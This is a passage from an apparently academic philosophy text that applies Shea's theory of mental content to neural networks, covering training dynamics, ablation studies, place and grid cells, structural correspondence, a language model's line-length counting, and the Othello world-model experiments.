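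The difference matters on some theories of function. Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, holds that a trait's function is whatever it did that led to it being reproduced, or merely retained, in preference to others in a population. His main example is competition between synapses, the junctions between nerve cells. If a kitten cannot see with one eye in its first months, most cells in its visual cortex come to respond only to the other eye. If it cannot see with either eye, the cells keep their normal responsiveness to both, so disuse alone cannot explain the loss. The active synapses drive out the inactive ones, and on Garson's view those that remain acquire the function of doing what kept them there. He contrasts this with Hebb's rule, by which a connection grows stronger when one cell often activates another. This process doesn't require competition,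 so he thinks it creates no new functions and at most amplifies existing ones.

Garson doesn't discuss gradient descent, but his theory seems to count against it as a source of functions. When a weight in ALCOVE grows, no other weight has to disappear. If size and brightness both predict the right box, their weights compete weakly, because whichever grows faster leaves less error for the other to remove. But both weights stay, so they hardly count as a population in which some members survive at the expense of others.

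However, Hebb's rule strengthens a connection whatever effect this has on behaviour, whereas gradient descent changes a weight according to its effect on the error. That effect is therefore part of the reason why the weight has its present value. Garson defends his theory on the grounds that functions should explain why a trait is there, differ from lucky side effects, and allow for malfunction. Functions based on a history of training can meet all three requirements. He brings in populations largely for a separate reason, which is that hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones and might otherwise count as having functions. Shea can exclude rocks on other grounds, since they do not respond to inputs or learn.

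Shea does not mention selection in his learning clause, which he means to cover near misses and the bad effects of failure. He does not work through a step of gradient descent, but one is easy to check against his wording. Suppose a single unit outputs the probability that an object belongs in box A. Its output is 1/(1 + e^(−*wx*)), where *x* is the input and *w* is the weight. If *x* is 1 and *w* starts at 0, the output is 0.5. The object is an A, so the target is 1. If the error is the negative logarithm of the probability, its slope with respect to *w* is (output − target) × input, or −0.5. With a step size of 1, *w* rises to 0.5 and the output to about 0.62, while the error falls from 0.69 to 0.47. Another step raises the output to about 0.71.

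Like the one-weight network, the unit improved without ever having been right. It changed because its output of 0.5 was wrong, not because it was nearly right. An output of 0.01 would have given a slope of −0.99, almost twice as steep. The unit is more like Shea's rat in the water tank, which learns from the unpleasantness of swimming. Both change because of what follows from getting the answer wrong, and the worse the unit's answer, the more it changes. As the output approaches 1, the slope approaches zero and the weight settles. In this sense, correct behaviour does stabilize the weights that produce it.

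The adjustments that teach a network about one kind of input constantly risk undoing what it learned about another, as Shea (2021) points out in *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*. If a change made for some B object spoils the sorting of exemplar 1, the error returns the next time exemplar 1 appears, and the weights move back. The finished network therefore sorts exemplar 1 correctly partly because its earlier errors were corrected. That seems enough for Shea's learning clause, although someone who thinks that functions require selection among variants will want more.

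### Patterns and clusters as vehicles

ALCOVE is also unusual in having a separate hidden node for each object. In most networks, a hidden node responds to many different inputs, and researchers who try to say what it represents often end up with a long list joined by "or". Two networks with the same design and training data can also end up with quite different weights, depending on their random starting points. Describing single nodes would then miss what the two networks have in common.

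In *Content and its vehicles in connectionist systems*, Shea (2007) urged philosophers to be explicit about which entities in a network bear content. ("Connectionist system" is an older name for a neural network.) We can treat the activation of each node in a hidden layer as a coordinate, so that each input corresponds to a point in a space with one dimension per node. After training, these points often fall into clusters, and Shea proposes that the clusters are the vehicles, the entities that bear content. Suppose that a layer has two nodes, and that two trains produce the points (0.9, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.3), while a cherry produces (0.1, 0.7). A second network might put the trains at (0.2, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.2) and the cherry at (0.9, 0.9). The activations of individual nodes differ between the two networks, but both networks group the trains together and keep the cherry apart.

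Nearby points give the next layer similar inputs, so it tends to treat them similarly. This can explain how a network handles new samples correctly. A picture of an unfamiliar train lands in the cluster that earlier trains produced, and the later layers respond as they did to those trains. In his 2018 book, Shea says that such clusters represent properties of the samples that caused them to develop. On his theory, this is because the process that forms a cluster also stabilizes the behaviour it supports.

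NETtalk, a 1987 network that learned to convert written English into speech sounds, shows how a cluster acquires its content. Shea's *Representational Development Need Not Be Explicable-By-Content* describes how training caused the hidden layer to separate vowels from consonants, although the target outputs specified only individual sounds. Activity in the hidden layer carried some correlational information even when the weights were random, but the network did not yet rely on it. After training, the division between vowels and consonants helped the network find the right sound. Shea applies an earlier theory of his own here, but an account based on UE information should assign the same content, since the correlation with vowels is part of how the trained network does its job. He also stresses that the network did not infer the new contents from old ones. Training produced the clusters by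 acting on individual nodes and connections, many of which represented nothing by themselves.

In his 2021 paper on computation, Shea likewise treats patterns across a layer as the vehicles in deep networks, and asks how networks get from one pattern to the next. He calls a step *content-specific* if it tends to lead from truth to truth only because of the particular contents involved. Moving from "Fido is a dog" to "Fido barks" is reliable because of facts about dogs, which don't help us draw conclusions from "Polly is a parrot". By contrast, the inference from "All sparrows fly" and "Abe is a sparrow" to "Abe flies" follows a pattern that works for any subject.

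By this definition, ALCOVE's step from exemplar 1 to category A is content-specific, since it would not help to categorize exemplar 2. Shea suggests that most steps in a basic deep network are also content-specific. He cites an analysis of an image classifier in which successive layers seemed to turn edges into shapes and textures, and those into parts of objects. He treats this as an empirical question and allows for exceptions, such as components of language models that attend to whichever word is the object of a sentence. Networks with a separate memory store can also apply the same procedure, such as comparing similarity, to whatever they retrieve.

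This bears on whether such a network implements an algorithm at all, as the definition of UE information requires. Shea argues that the network as a whole does not work like a look-up table, even though it relies on a long list of specific transitions, because later layers can use the result of an early step many times. What the network has learned about trains or dogs is *implicit* in its dispositions to pass from one pattern to another, and only the patterns themselves are explicit representations. A fact could therefore shape everything a network does without any activation having that fact as its content.

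### Finding the parts that matter

A pattern that carries information may still play no part in the task. Researchers had recorded a signal in one area of the brain and widely assumed it was important. Shea mentions a later experiment in which a team suppressed the signal with a drug and found no change in behaviour. We can run the same kind of test far more thoroughly on a network.

In *Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation*, Nam, Campbell and colleagues (2025) used a small network that answers questions about 350 animals. It takes an animal and one of 36 kinds of question, such as what the animal does or what category it belongs to, and picks out the right features from a list of 2,896. A layer of 24 units encodes the kind of question. The researchers *ablated* units in this layer, setting their activations to zero, and measured how well the network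 still performed. A *mask* specifies which of the 24 units stay on, so there are 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible masks.

An ordinary ablation study estimates how likely the network is to be correct, given a mask. Nam and colleagues used Bayes' rule to estimate how likely each mask is, given that the network was correct. They weighted masks by the odds of success, *p*/(1 − *p*), so a mask that leaves performance at 0.95 counts 19 times as much as one that leaves it at 0.5. A unit that is on in about half of the weighted masks makes no difference to that kind of question. The network depends on a unit that is nearly always on, while a unit that is nearly always off interferes with performance. The researchers defined a unit's *importance* as one minus the entropy of this on-or-off distribution, which gives 0 for a unit that is on half the time, about 0.53 for one on 90% of the time, and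 1 for one that is always on.

Across ten separately trained copies of the network, importance rose with activation (a correlation of 0.66), but many highly active units had little importance, so judging by activation alone would have overestimated their role. Knowing whether a single unit was on typically reduced the uncertainty about which question the network was answering by about 4%, while knowing the whole mask reduced it by about 83% on average. This supports Shea's view that the vehicles are usually patterns, though the units need not combine in a complicated way. With 24 units, contributions of about 4% each would add up to more than the 83% for the whole mask, and by a separate measure, dependencies between units accounted for under 5% of the entropy.

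Looking at whole masks also helps with a weakness that Shea acknowledges in his test. If a system has a backup, weakening one component may do no harm even though that component contributes to the system's success. Suppose that a network succeeds as long as either of two units is on. Removing one at a time would suggest that neither matters. Three of the four possible masks succeed, and each unit is on in two of those three, so the importance of each is only about 0.08. But among these three masks the units are never both off, so they are not independent, and comparing their joint distribution with their separate ones would show this.

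The method finds the units that matter to a task, which is only part of finding UE information. It does not determine what those units correlate with, or which correlation explains the success. In ALCOVE, ablation could confirm that the network needs node 1 to sort exemplar 1, but not whether the node represents the object or its category. Ablation also tests the finished network, often by putting it into states that never occurred in training, whereas Shea's definition concerns how the behaviour became stable. Nam and colleagues chose a network with a separate layer for the task because it was easy to check, but a large model would require approximations, since every extra unit doubles the number of masks.

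## Maps in rats and in trained networks: content from structure

Each exemplar node in ALCOVE gets its content from what its own activity correlates with. A dot on a map, by contrast, is useful to a traveller mainly because of its distance from the other dots. Shea argues that brains can use relations between their internal states in a similar way. His main example is the rat's *hippocampus*, a brain region that supports memory and navigation.

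The hippocampus contains *place cells*, each of which fires mainly when the animal is in one particular location. When a rat is in a square box, one cell might fire only in the top right corner and another only halfway down the left side. Together, place cells accurately indicate where the rat is, which can help it learn, for example, that pulling a lever in the top right corner brings food. But learning this requires only a correlation between one cell and one place. Poldrack (2020) points out in *The physics of representation* that neighbouring place cells do not necessarily respond to neighbouring places, so the cells' positions in the brain do not form a map either.

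What makes the cells a map is *co-activation*. Cells for nearby places tend to set one another off, probably because they have often fired in succession while the rat explored. When the rat rests, the cells fire in sequences that its current location does not drive. Some sequences retrace routes it has taken. Others run ahead along a route it is about to take, often towards food. Shea supposes that the rat plans with these sequences, running through several that lead to the food and following the shortest. (The real search probably spreads across many cells at once.)

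Suppose a rat at A has previously found food at T. One chain of co-activation runs through the cells for A, B, C and T, and another through those for A, D, E, F, G and T. If each step takes 10 milliseconds, the sequences take 30 and 50 milliseconds, and the rat takes the shorter route through B and C. Now suppose a stray connection links the cells for D and T, which are far apart. The sequence A, D, T takes only 20 milliseconds, so the rat sets off on the longer route through D. On Shea's theory, co-activation of two place cells represents that their places are close together. The stray connection therefore misrepresents D as close to T, which explains the rat's poor choice.

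### Why a match is not enough

Shea defines a *structural correspondence* as a mapping that preserves relations. Relation V on a set of vehicles corresponds to relation H on a set of entities if and only if some function *f* maps the vehicles onto the entities and, for every pair of vehicles,

V(*v*ᵢ, *v*ⱼ) ↔ H(*f*(*v*ᵢ), *f*(*v*ⱼ)),

where the double arrow means "if and only if". In the rat, V is co-activation, H is closeness in space, and *f* takes each cell to its place. The two relations can be of quite different kinds, and two cells can map to the same place.

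This definition is very easy to satisfy. Four macaques with a dominance ranking can be paired with any four coins in 24 ways. For any pairing, we can stipulate that one coin "outranks" another if its macaque outranks the other's. The coins then match the macaques perfectly, but only because we defined the relation between the coins to ensure it. Shea remarks that the pebbles on Horse Guards Parade in London already corresponded, in this sense, to the settlements, mountains and rivers of India before the Survey of India mapped the country. The Survey's achievement was to produce a map on which a relation that people could readily use, distance on paper, matched one that mattered to the colonial government, distance on the ground.

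Shea accordingly restricts both sides. A structural correspondence is *exploitable* if and only if

- processing in the system is systematically sensitive to relation V, and
- relation H and the entities it relates are significant to the system, given its task functions.

"Systematically" means that V has the same sort of effect wherever it occurs. The rat's brain treats each co-activation as one step of a route, whichever two cells are involved. It does not respond to the cells' colours, so a match between those colours and something in the world would not be exploitable. V must also exist independently of how the system reacts. If a system only looked up a response to each symbol, we could define a relation between symbols that produce similar responses, but we would have made that relation up, like the ranking of the coins, and the system would not be using it.

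An exploitable correspondence becomes a *UE structural correspondence*, which is enough for content, if it plays an unmediated role in explaining how the system performs its task functions through an algorithm. The relation V holding between two vehicles then represents that the relation H holds between the entities they map to. The match can be approximate. If several slightly different scales of distance explain the rat's success equally well, the content is indeterminate between them.

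Shea distinguishes using a structural correspondence from using a relation for the information it carries. In a structural representation, a relation between vehicles represents a relation between the things those vehicles represent. This distinction answers the objection that correlation alone explains the content, since co-activation of two cells makes it more probable that their places are close. For comparison, the difference between the angles of a person's eyes carries information about how far away an object is, and her brain may use it to guide her hand. But that difference represents the object's distance, not a relation between the directions of her eyes.

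Structure can also supply content that correlation cannot. If a new place cell did not respond to the rat's location but had the right connections to other place cells, it would represent a place because of those connections. Even an accidental match could be useful. If an ant's track in the sand happened to look like Winston Churchill, someone could use it to compare the distance between Churchill's eyes with the length of his nose.

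### Structure that goes unused

Vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for eagles, leopards and snakes. Eagles are usually highest off the ground, leopards lower and snakes lowest, so the calls have a corresponding order. But a monkey responds to each call without comparing it with the others, so the order represents nothing.

Honeybee dances carry UE information but do not form a structural representation, because each dance guides its own flight and the bees do not use the difference between two dances to decide where to go. This case is easier to mistake for structural representation because the dances are related in an orderly and visible way, and longer runs indicate more distant food. Shea follows Godfrey-Smith in calling this property *organization*. Because of it, a slightly inaccurate dance still sends the other bees in roughly the right direction, and the same mechanism can handle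 directions that no earlier dance has indicated.

A system can contain a structure that matches the world without using that match, as a toy car described by the philosopher Robert Cummins shows. A pin in the slot of a card steers the car, and the bends in the slot match the bends in a track. As the wheels turn, they draw the card past the pin. If the car starts in the right place, the pin stays at the point on the card that corresponds to the car's position, so the car uses distances on the card as a stand-in for distances along the track. If a sensor instead constantly detected the car's position and set the pin directly, the card would still match the track, but the car would no longer be using that match.

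### How similarity spaces form

A network's layer can contain an equally tidy match. The activation space where clusters form is a *similarity space*, in which the distance between two points measures how much two patterns differ. Researchers often compare such spaces across brains and networks, but their shape depends partly on the method of analysis. Poldrack notes that there is no single correct space in which to compare patterns, and that standard methods do not always recover the structure of brain areas whose role neuroscientists already know.

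People sometimes seem to use distances of this kind. When people judge how alike two objects are, peculiarities in each person's judgements correspond to peculiarities in that person's neural similarity space. Shea infers that their brains are probably measuring the distance between two patterns of neural activity. If feedback on such judgements has stabilized the behaviour, the distance represents how similar the objects are.

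In a network, we can follow how a similarity space forms. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, worked out the mathematics for a *deep linear network*, whose units only multiply and add. The input identifies an item, such as a canary, salmon, oak or rose, and the network learns to output its properties. Gradient descent strengthens each distinction among the items along an S-shaped curve. If a distinction starts with a tiny strength ε and ends with strength *s*, learning it takes about

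*t* = (τ/*s*) ln(*s*/ε),

where τ depends on the learning rate. Distinctions that account for more of the data have a larger *s*, so the network learns them sooner.

To put numbers on this, suppose that all four items grow, both animals move, both plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own. Then *s* is about 1.73 for the distinction between animals and plants, and 1 for the distinction between canary and salmon. With ε at 0.001, the network learns these distinctions in about 4.3 and 6.9 units of time. The hidden layer changes accordingly:

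| Distance in the hidden layer | After 2.5 units of time | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Canary to salmon | 0.51 | 1.41 |
| Canary to oak | 1.21 | 1.65 |

Early in training, the hidden patterns for the two animals are close together and far from the pattern for the oak. Later they move apart, but they remain closer to each other than to the oak's. Saxe and colleagues also show that if two networks start from different small random weights, their hidden patterns differ by little more than a rotation, which leaves these distances unchanged.

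This structure arises during training, from the same weight changes that reduce the error. Shea allows a correspondence to form while feedback is stabilizing the behaviour that relies on it.

It is less clear that this network relies on the distances, because it processes one item at a time and no later step compares the canary's pattern with the salmon's. Shea does not discuss the case, but by his definitions the distances seem to be like the differences between bee dances. They may help the network generalise to new items, as clusters do, but that is organisation, and any content the patterns have comes from correlation. The same distances could acquire structural content if we added a component that measured the distance between two patterns and trained the whole network to judge similarity.

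### Colours and cities in language models

Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, turns Shea's restrictions into two questions. The first, *causal sensitivity*, is whether later processing responds to the relation between vehicles. The second, *success relevance*, is whether the system's success depends on how closely that relation matches the structure in the world.

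One of Williams's examples is a 2021 study by Abdou and colleagues, who gave text-trained language models prompts containing colour words and compared the resulting activations with a standard three-dimensional map of colours. Words for similar colours tended to produce similar activations, although the match was modest. But words for similar colours may also occur in similar contexts, so the models might be using a match between their activations and patterns of word use. The match with the colours themselves would then be a side effect. The comparison also does not test whether the models use the distances between activations at all.

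Interventions suggest that some processing depends on the direction from one point to another. Merullo and colleagues extracted the vector that a model added to its activations when it went from "Poland" to "Warsaw". Adding the same vector in other prompts could turn "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu", though it had no effect in 37% of cases.

In another experiment, Chen and colleagues used probes to find directions in two models' activations that matched latitude and longitude. Pushing a city's activation away from its correct coordinates made the models considerably worse at identifying the city's country, while pushing it closer helped only slightly. Williams objects that the researchers did not test rival correspondences, such as one between the activations and the words that tend to occur near each city's name. He proposes making each correspondence closer in turn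 to see which improves performance more. This test would be the structural version of Shea's, which strengthens and weakens a correlation. What counts as an improvement depends on the model's training.

Even this would not settle whether the content is structural. Moving one city's activation changes its distance from every other city's, but it also weakens the activation's own correlation with that city's location, so a model that inferred the country from each city's activation alone would also do worse. To show that a model uses the distances between activations, we would need a task in which it has to work with two or more locations at once, such as finding which of two cities is nearer to a third.

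### Grid cells and their imitators

Rats have *grid cells* next to the hippocampus. Each cell fires at many places, which form a hexagonal lattice across the floor. Grid cells come in modules, and the cells in a module have the same lattice, shifted by different amounts. *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026) reviews the evidence that grid cells support *path integration*, keeping track of one's position by adding up one's own movements. For example, mice were worse at path integration after researchers disrupted their grid cells, even though other spatial cells still worked.

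The shifts between lattices make this task easier. Suppose grid cell 1 is active and the rat takes a step north. The next cell to fire should be the one whose lattice lies one step north of cell 1's. This holds wherever cell 1 fires. A relation between cells therefore matches a relation between places, and measured connections between cells are consistent with a mechanism that uses this relation between cells. By Shea's definitions, the match looks like a good candidate for a UE structural correspondence.

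In 2018, Banino and colleagues reported that units resembling grid cells emerged in an artificial agent trained to navigate. Later work complicated the conclusion that anything that learns to navigate will discover the brain's solution. Dorrell and Whittington mention a concern that the units were no more grid-like than smoothed random noise. Li, Deng and Wang (2020), in *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, found grid-like behaviour even in networks trained on tasks unrelated to space. They took this as evidence that the grid is an efficient code in general, but it also means that we can't infer what a network is doing from finding a grid in it.

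A longer dispute concerned networks that learn to predict the activity of simulated place cells. Sorscher and colleagues obtained hexagonal grids by giving each simulated cell a "Mexican hat" response, with a central peak and a surrounding dip. This shape favours patterns that repeat at a particular spacing, and ruling out negative activity then makes those patterns hexagonal. Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete objected that the result depended on such choices, and replies and counter-replies followed. A simple bump fits real place cells better than the Mexican hat does, and many choices that are more realistic produce no grids.

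The task also affects which grids form. Without path integration, these models tend to produce two sets of grids at an angle of 30 degrees to each other, which rats do not have. Adding path integration lines the grids up. Dorrell and Whittington conclude that grid cells are best explained as a precise and biologically feasible code for position that also supports path integration. But path integration does not require grids, since the network in *Learning place cells and remapping by decoding the cognitive map* (2025) does it without any grid cells. Other models develop grids under a variety of constraints.

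The dispute is about why grids appear, but what a network does with them matters more for Shea's theory. Schøyen, Pettersen and colleagues (2023), in *Coherently remapping toroidal cells but not Grid cells*, tested this in a network of 4,096 units trained to path-integrate in three simulated environments. The network developed grid-like units, but removing the most grid-like ones did about as much damage as removing units at random. A different set of 604 units was far more important. Most of them responded in parallel bands across the floor, and their combined activity traced out a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, on which a point has two circular coordinates. Only 56 of them were also among the 604 most grid-like units, whereas about 89 would be expected by chance.

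The torus survived the random removal of 200 units. Removing 50 of the band-like units weakened it, and removing 200 of them destroyed it and almost all of the network's ability to path-integrate. Dorrell and Whittington describe an explanation by Chu and colleagues, in which such networks split path integration into movement along two directions. On this account, band-like units track each direction, and the network then builds the grids from them because its training targets favour grids.

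The network does not seem to use these grids to track its position, although they closely resemble those in the rat's brain. The band-like units are better candidates for the vehicles, and the relations among them may have structural content. The experiment does not quite establish that they do, because deleting a unit removes its own correlation with position as well as its relations to other units. A more precise intervention would preserve every unit's activity but change which unit drives which when the simulated animal moves.

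### A language model that measures its lines

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied a case where the comparison between vehicles is easier to see. They examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic, where they work. Much of the text in pretraining has lines of limited width, so predicting the next token sometimes means predicting a line break. In one prompt, lines are limited to 50 characters and the current line has reached 42. The next word, "aluminum", would add ten characters, including its space and full stop, so the model should start a new line. But the model receives only tokens, without character counts.

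The researchers averaged the model's activations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variation. A linear probe can still predict the count from them with an R² of 0.985 (1 would be perfect), so the probe's success does not show that the model stores the count on a straight scale. The researchers also found ten components of the activations that each respond to a range of counts, such as 35 to 55, and compared them to place cells along a track. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms*, a follow-up on openly available models, found similar components, but automatically generated descriptions of them often missed their role in counting.

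The curve lets the model compare the count with the width of earlier lines, which it represents on a second curve. It makes this comparison with *attention heads*, components that draw information from earlier tokens according to how well a vector at the current token matches a vector at each earlier one. Certain heads rotate one curve relative to the other, so that each count lines up with a slightly greater width. If the offset is five characters, a count of 45 best matches a width of 50, and a count of 75 best matches a width of 80. A strong match therefore indicates that the line is nearly full, whatever its width. If the numbers lay on a straight scale, the model could only stretch or shift them, which would not produce a match at a particular difference. One head alone gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 characters remaining, but several heads with different offsets can together distinguish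 them.

Interventions supported this account. When the researchers erased the part of the activations that carries the count, the model's predictions became much worse only where the next token was a line break. They also replaced the activation for 42 characters with the average for other counts, and changing just the six dimensions was enough to alter whether the model broke the line.

This meets Shea's requirement of sensitivity better than the colour and city studies do. The vehicles for the current count and the line width are both active in a single prediction, unlike two bee dances, and the heads respond to how these vehicles line up in the same way across many widths. The relation also matters to the task, since predicting the line break depends on the difference between the two lengths. A further test would be to shift the count and the width by the same amount, which should leave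 the prediction unchanged if it depends on the relation between them.

Whether the content is structural is less certain, and Shea has not given a verdict on the case. He explains animals' ability to compare two quantities of objects by correlations between internal states and each quantity. We could describe the model in the same way, with one state for each length and a step that compares them. The alignment of the two vehicles favours a structural reading because it stands for a relation between the lengths they represent, whereas the difference between the angles of the eyes stands for something else. On either reading, the vehicles represent lengths of text, so the case does not show that the model represents anything beyond its text.

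The researchers also disrupted the model's line-break predictions by inserting the characters "@@" into the ordinary prompt without changing the length of the line. In records of changes to computer code, "@@" can mark a place where counting should restart. The inserted characters drew the attention of heads that normally look back to the previous line break, and the model became less likely to predict a new line. Most of the 180 other pairs of characters they tried had only a moderate effect. A natural explanation on Shea's theory is that the model counted from the wrong place and so misrepresented the line as shorter than it was. Reading the count from the six dimensions after inserting "@@" would test this directly.

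## Networks trained only to predict the next item: Othello moves and words

Line widths are properties of text, and a language model is pretrained only on text. Its predictions do not affect which token it receives next, because the text has already been written. A robot that misjudges its position ends up in the wrong place, but a bad prediction in pretraining changes only the model's weights. It is therefore not obvious that the model has a task in Shea's sense or, if it does, that the task concerns anything outside the text.

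### Whether predicting can be a task

Shea's book does not cover pretraining, so we have to apply his definitions ourselves. Assigning a high probability to the actual next token fits his learning clause about as well as ALCOVE's sorting does, since gradient descent stabilizes both. The outcome also seems robust, because the model reaches it from many different passages, giving a different output for each. So predicting the next token looks like a task function.

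But Shea also requires that at least some of a system's task functions concern distal outcomes. A system that has such a function can also represent its own inputs or outputs, as intermediate steps in performing the task, but a system without one represents nothing. His example is a plant root that grows towards water by following the local concentration. The behaviour persisted because of how the root responds to water that is already touching it, so on Shea's view the root doesn't represent even the concentration at its tip.

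A pretrained model looks rather like the root. Its error depends only on how well its output matches a token that arrives at its own input one step later. On a strict reading, Shea's requirement would leave such a model with no representations at all, not even of text.

The flower that closes in the evening suggests a more generous reading. Closing changes nothing far from the plant, but Shea still counts it as a task when the plant can use both light and temperature to detect the same distal fact, that evening has come. On this reading, a task can concern a condition that the system never alters, as long as the condition helps explain the system's success and the system can detect it in more than one way. A network that only predicts might have such a task if a condition underlying the sequence explains its success.

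### A network that learned Othello from lists of moves

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) uses sequences of moves from a very simple world, the board game Othello. Two players, black and white, play on an eight-by-eight board that starts with four discs in the centre. A player must place a disc so that one or more of the opponent's discs lie in a straight line between it and another disc of the player's own colour. The trapped discs then change colour. Suppose a row holds a black disc, two white discs and an empty square, in that order. Black can play on the empty square, which turns both white discs black. If the first disc were white, that row would not allow the move. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the current colours of discs that may have changed colour several times.

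The researchers trained a small *transformer*, the kind of network behind current language models, to predict the next move from a list of earlier ones. Each of the 60 squares that players can fill had its own token. The network never received the rules, a picture of the board or the colour of any disc, and nothing in its input indicated which squares were neighbours. One version learned from a set of about 140,000 championship games. Another learned from 20 million games in which a program picked legal moves at random.

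On games it had not seen, the version trained on random games gave the highest probability to an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation, the researchers trained another copy after excluding every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of the possible games. Its error rate on the full range of games was still 0.02%.

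Training scored the network only on the probability it gave to the move that came next, not on whether the moves it predicted were legal. If ten moves are legal and the program picks among them at random, the network does best by giving each a probability of 0.1, for an average error of ln 10, or about 2.30. If it instead puts half its probability on illegal moves and divides the rest equally among the legal ones, the average error rises to ln 20, or about 3.00. Only differences like this, over millions of games, pushed the network towards legal moves.

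### From a readable board to a board in use

Li and colleagues then trained probes to read the state of each square (black, white or empty) from the network's activations. Linear probes, which only compute weighted sums of activations, were wrong about more than 20% of squares at every layer, compared with about 27% for an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer had an error rate as low as 1.7%, compared with about 26% for an untrained network.

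If content were simply a matter of carrying information, results like these would almost settle the question, and as *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* points out, there would be no special barrier to language models representing the world. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, asks for more. On her account, a pattern of activations represents a property of a system's inputs if it meets three criteria:

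- *Information*: the pattern carries information about the property.
- *Use*: the system uses that information to perform its task.
- *Misrepresentation*: the pattern could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property for some input.

To motivate the last of these, Harding imagines a model that wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A researcher suggests that the model classified "waltzes" as a verb. This could explain the mistake only if some state of the model can misrepresent the word.

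The Othello researchers tested whether the network uses the board information by changing its activations until the probe read one disc as the opposite colour, then letting the computation continue. They had to repeat the change at each later layer, because those layers also used information that the first change had not altered. Across 1,000 positions, the predicted moves differed from the legal moves on the edited board by an average of 0.12 moves, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. The intervention worked just as well for positions that no legal game could reach, where the average was 0.06 instead of 2.59. An edited network can therefore predict moves that are illegal in the real game but would be legal if the disc had changed colour. A network that misrepresented the disc's colour should make these errors, so the encoding of the board state seems to meet all three of Harding's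 criteria.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that a nonlinear probe might itself compute the board from information about the moves. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) objects to editing several layers in succession, since researchers would ideally make the edit at a single stage through which all later computation has to pass. The 2025 paper adds that editing just one layer had some effect in the original experiment.

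Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, largely answered the worry about probes. They trained linear probes to tell whether a disc belonged to the player whose turn it was ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). These probes were 99.6% accurate, compared with about 75% for linear probes trained on colour. The colour probes did worse because a disc is black if it is "mine" on an odd-numbered turn or "yours" on an even-numbered one, and a weighted sum cannot express that combination. Adding a single vector to the activations at each layer was enough to switch a disc from one side to the other, with an average of 0.10 errors. Adding a different vector could remove a disc from the encoded board, with an average of 0.02 errors.

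Because Shea rules out mediated explanations, the content of these states is closer to "this disc belongs to the player to move" than to "this disc is black". The rule for a legal move refers to the player's own discs and the opponent's, not to black and white. A correlation with black discs would therefore explain a correct prediction only if we added whose turn it is, while a correlation with the player's own discs explains it without that addition.

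### How Harding's criteria differ from Shea's

Harding offers her criteria as building blocks for different theories of content, and uses varitel semantics to illustrate them. Her information criterion matches Shea's correlational information. She describes showing that a system uses information as a first step towards explaining how it performs its task. She leaves open what it takes for a network to implement an algorithm and for information to play an unmediated role.

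She also defines a task more loosely than Shea does, as a set of inputs with some measure of how good the outputs are. Someone could score the Othello network on how often it predicts moves at the edge of the board, and some of its states might meet all three criteria relative to that task. For Shea, those states would gain no content from the task, because nothing has stabilized the outcome or designed the network to produce it.

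In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found that linear probes could tell from the network's activations whether a move was legal and, if not, whether it had landed on an occupied square, failed to trap any discs, or been legal only for the other player. But every game in training was legal, so a correlation with rule-breaking cannot have helped to stabilize the network's predictions. Cao and colleagues also have not tested whether these directions in the activations affect what the network predicts. So although probes can read rule-breaking from these directions, on present evidence the directions don't carry UE information about it.

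*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that tying representation to a particular task makes claims about what a model represents less general. It also rejects the misrepresentation criterion, arguing that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) considers the criterion redundant for its purposes because its standards already require a model's beliefs to be accurate.

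The complaint about generality also applies to Shea, because he makes content relative to task functions, though a system's history limits which tasks count. He could accept that misrepresentation need not be a separate test. If a state's content is the condition that explains success, the state is wrong whenever that condition fails to hold, so there is no need to show separately that it can be wrong.

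### Replications, and a network without a coherent board

The Othello result has held up well for the network trained on random games. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared the linear probes with a baseline that predicts the board from where players had placed discs, without tracking which discs had changed sides. The probe for colours was 74.5% accurate, below the baseline, while the probe for "mine" and "yours" was 98.6% accurate, achieving 92% of the possible improvement over the baseline. Earlier work summarised in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) found linear representations of the board even in a network with one layer and one attention head.

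That paper also describes a two-step procedure in which the network updates its encoding of the board and then uses it to predict legal moves. The procedure matters for Shea because he requires an algorithm as well as a correlation. Cao and colleagues mention a study by Lin and colleagues that traced part of the first step to a single unit. The unit becomes active after a move that traps discs, and changes the encoded board so that those discs switch sides.

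Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the network often computed the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete, correct board. Late in a game most empty squares are legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough. Yet editing the network's representation of the board still changed the predictions in these positions almost as reliably as before, with 0.112 errors on average. The network apparently has more than one way to find legal moves, and only some of them need the complete board.

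The championship version did worse in a stricter test. According to Cao and colleagues, Vafa and colleagues found that it does not treat the same position as the same state. It may predict a move after one opening but not after another that leads to the same board. When the researchers replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, it went on to produce mostly invalid games. Cao and colleagues conclude that a network can rely on the statistics of familiar sequences even when it predicts legal moves and a probe can recover an accurate board from it.

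The warning is fair, though the contrast was less stark in the original experiment. The championship network made far more illegal predictions than the other version, and even the best nonlinear probes misclassified 9.4% of its squares. On Shea's theory, a network that lacks a coherent representation of the board might still represent something. What it represented would depend on whatever explained its correct predictions, such as local patterns of moves.

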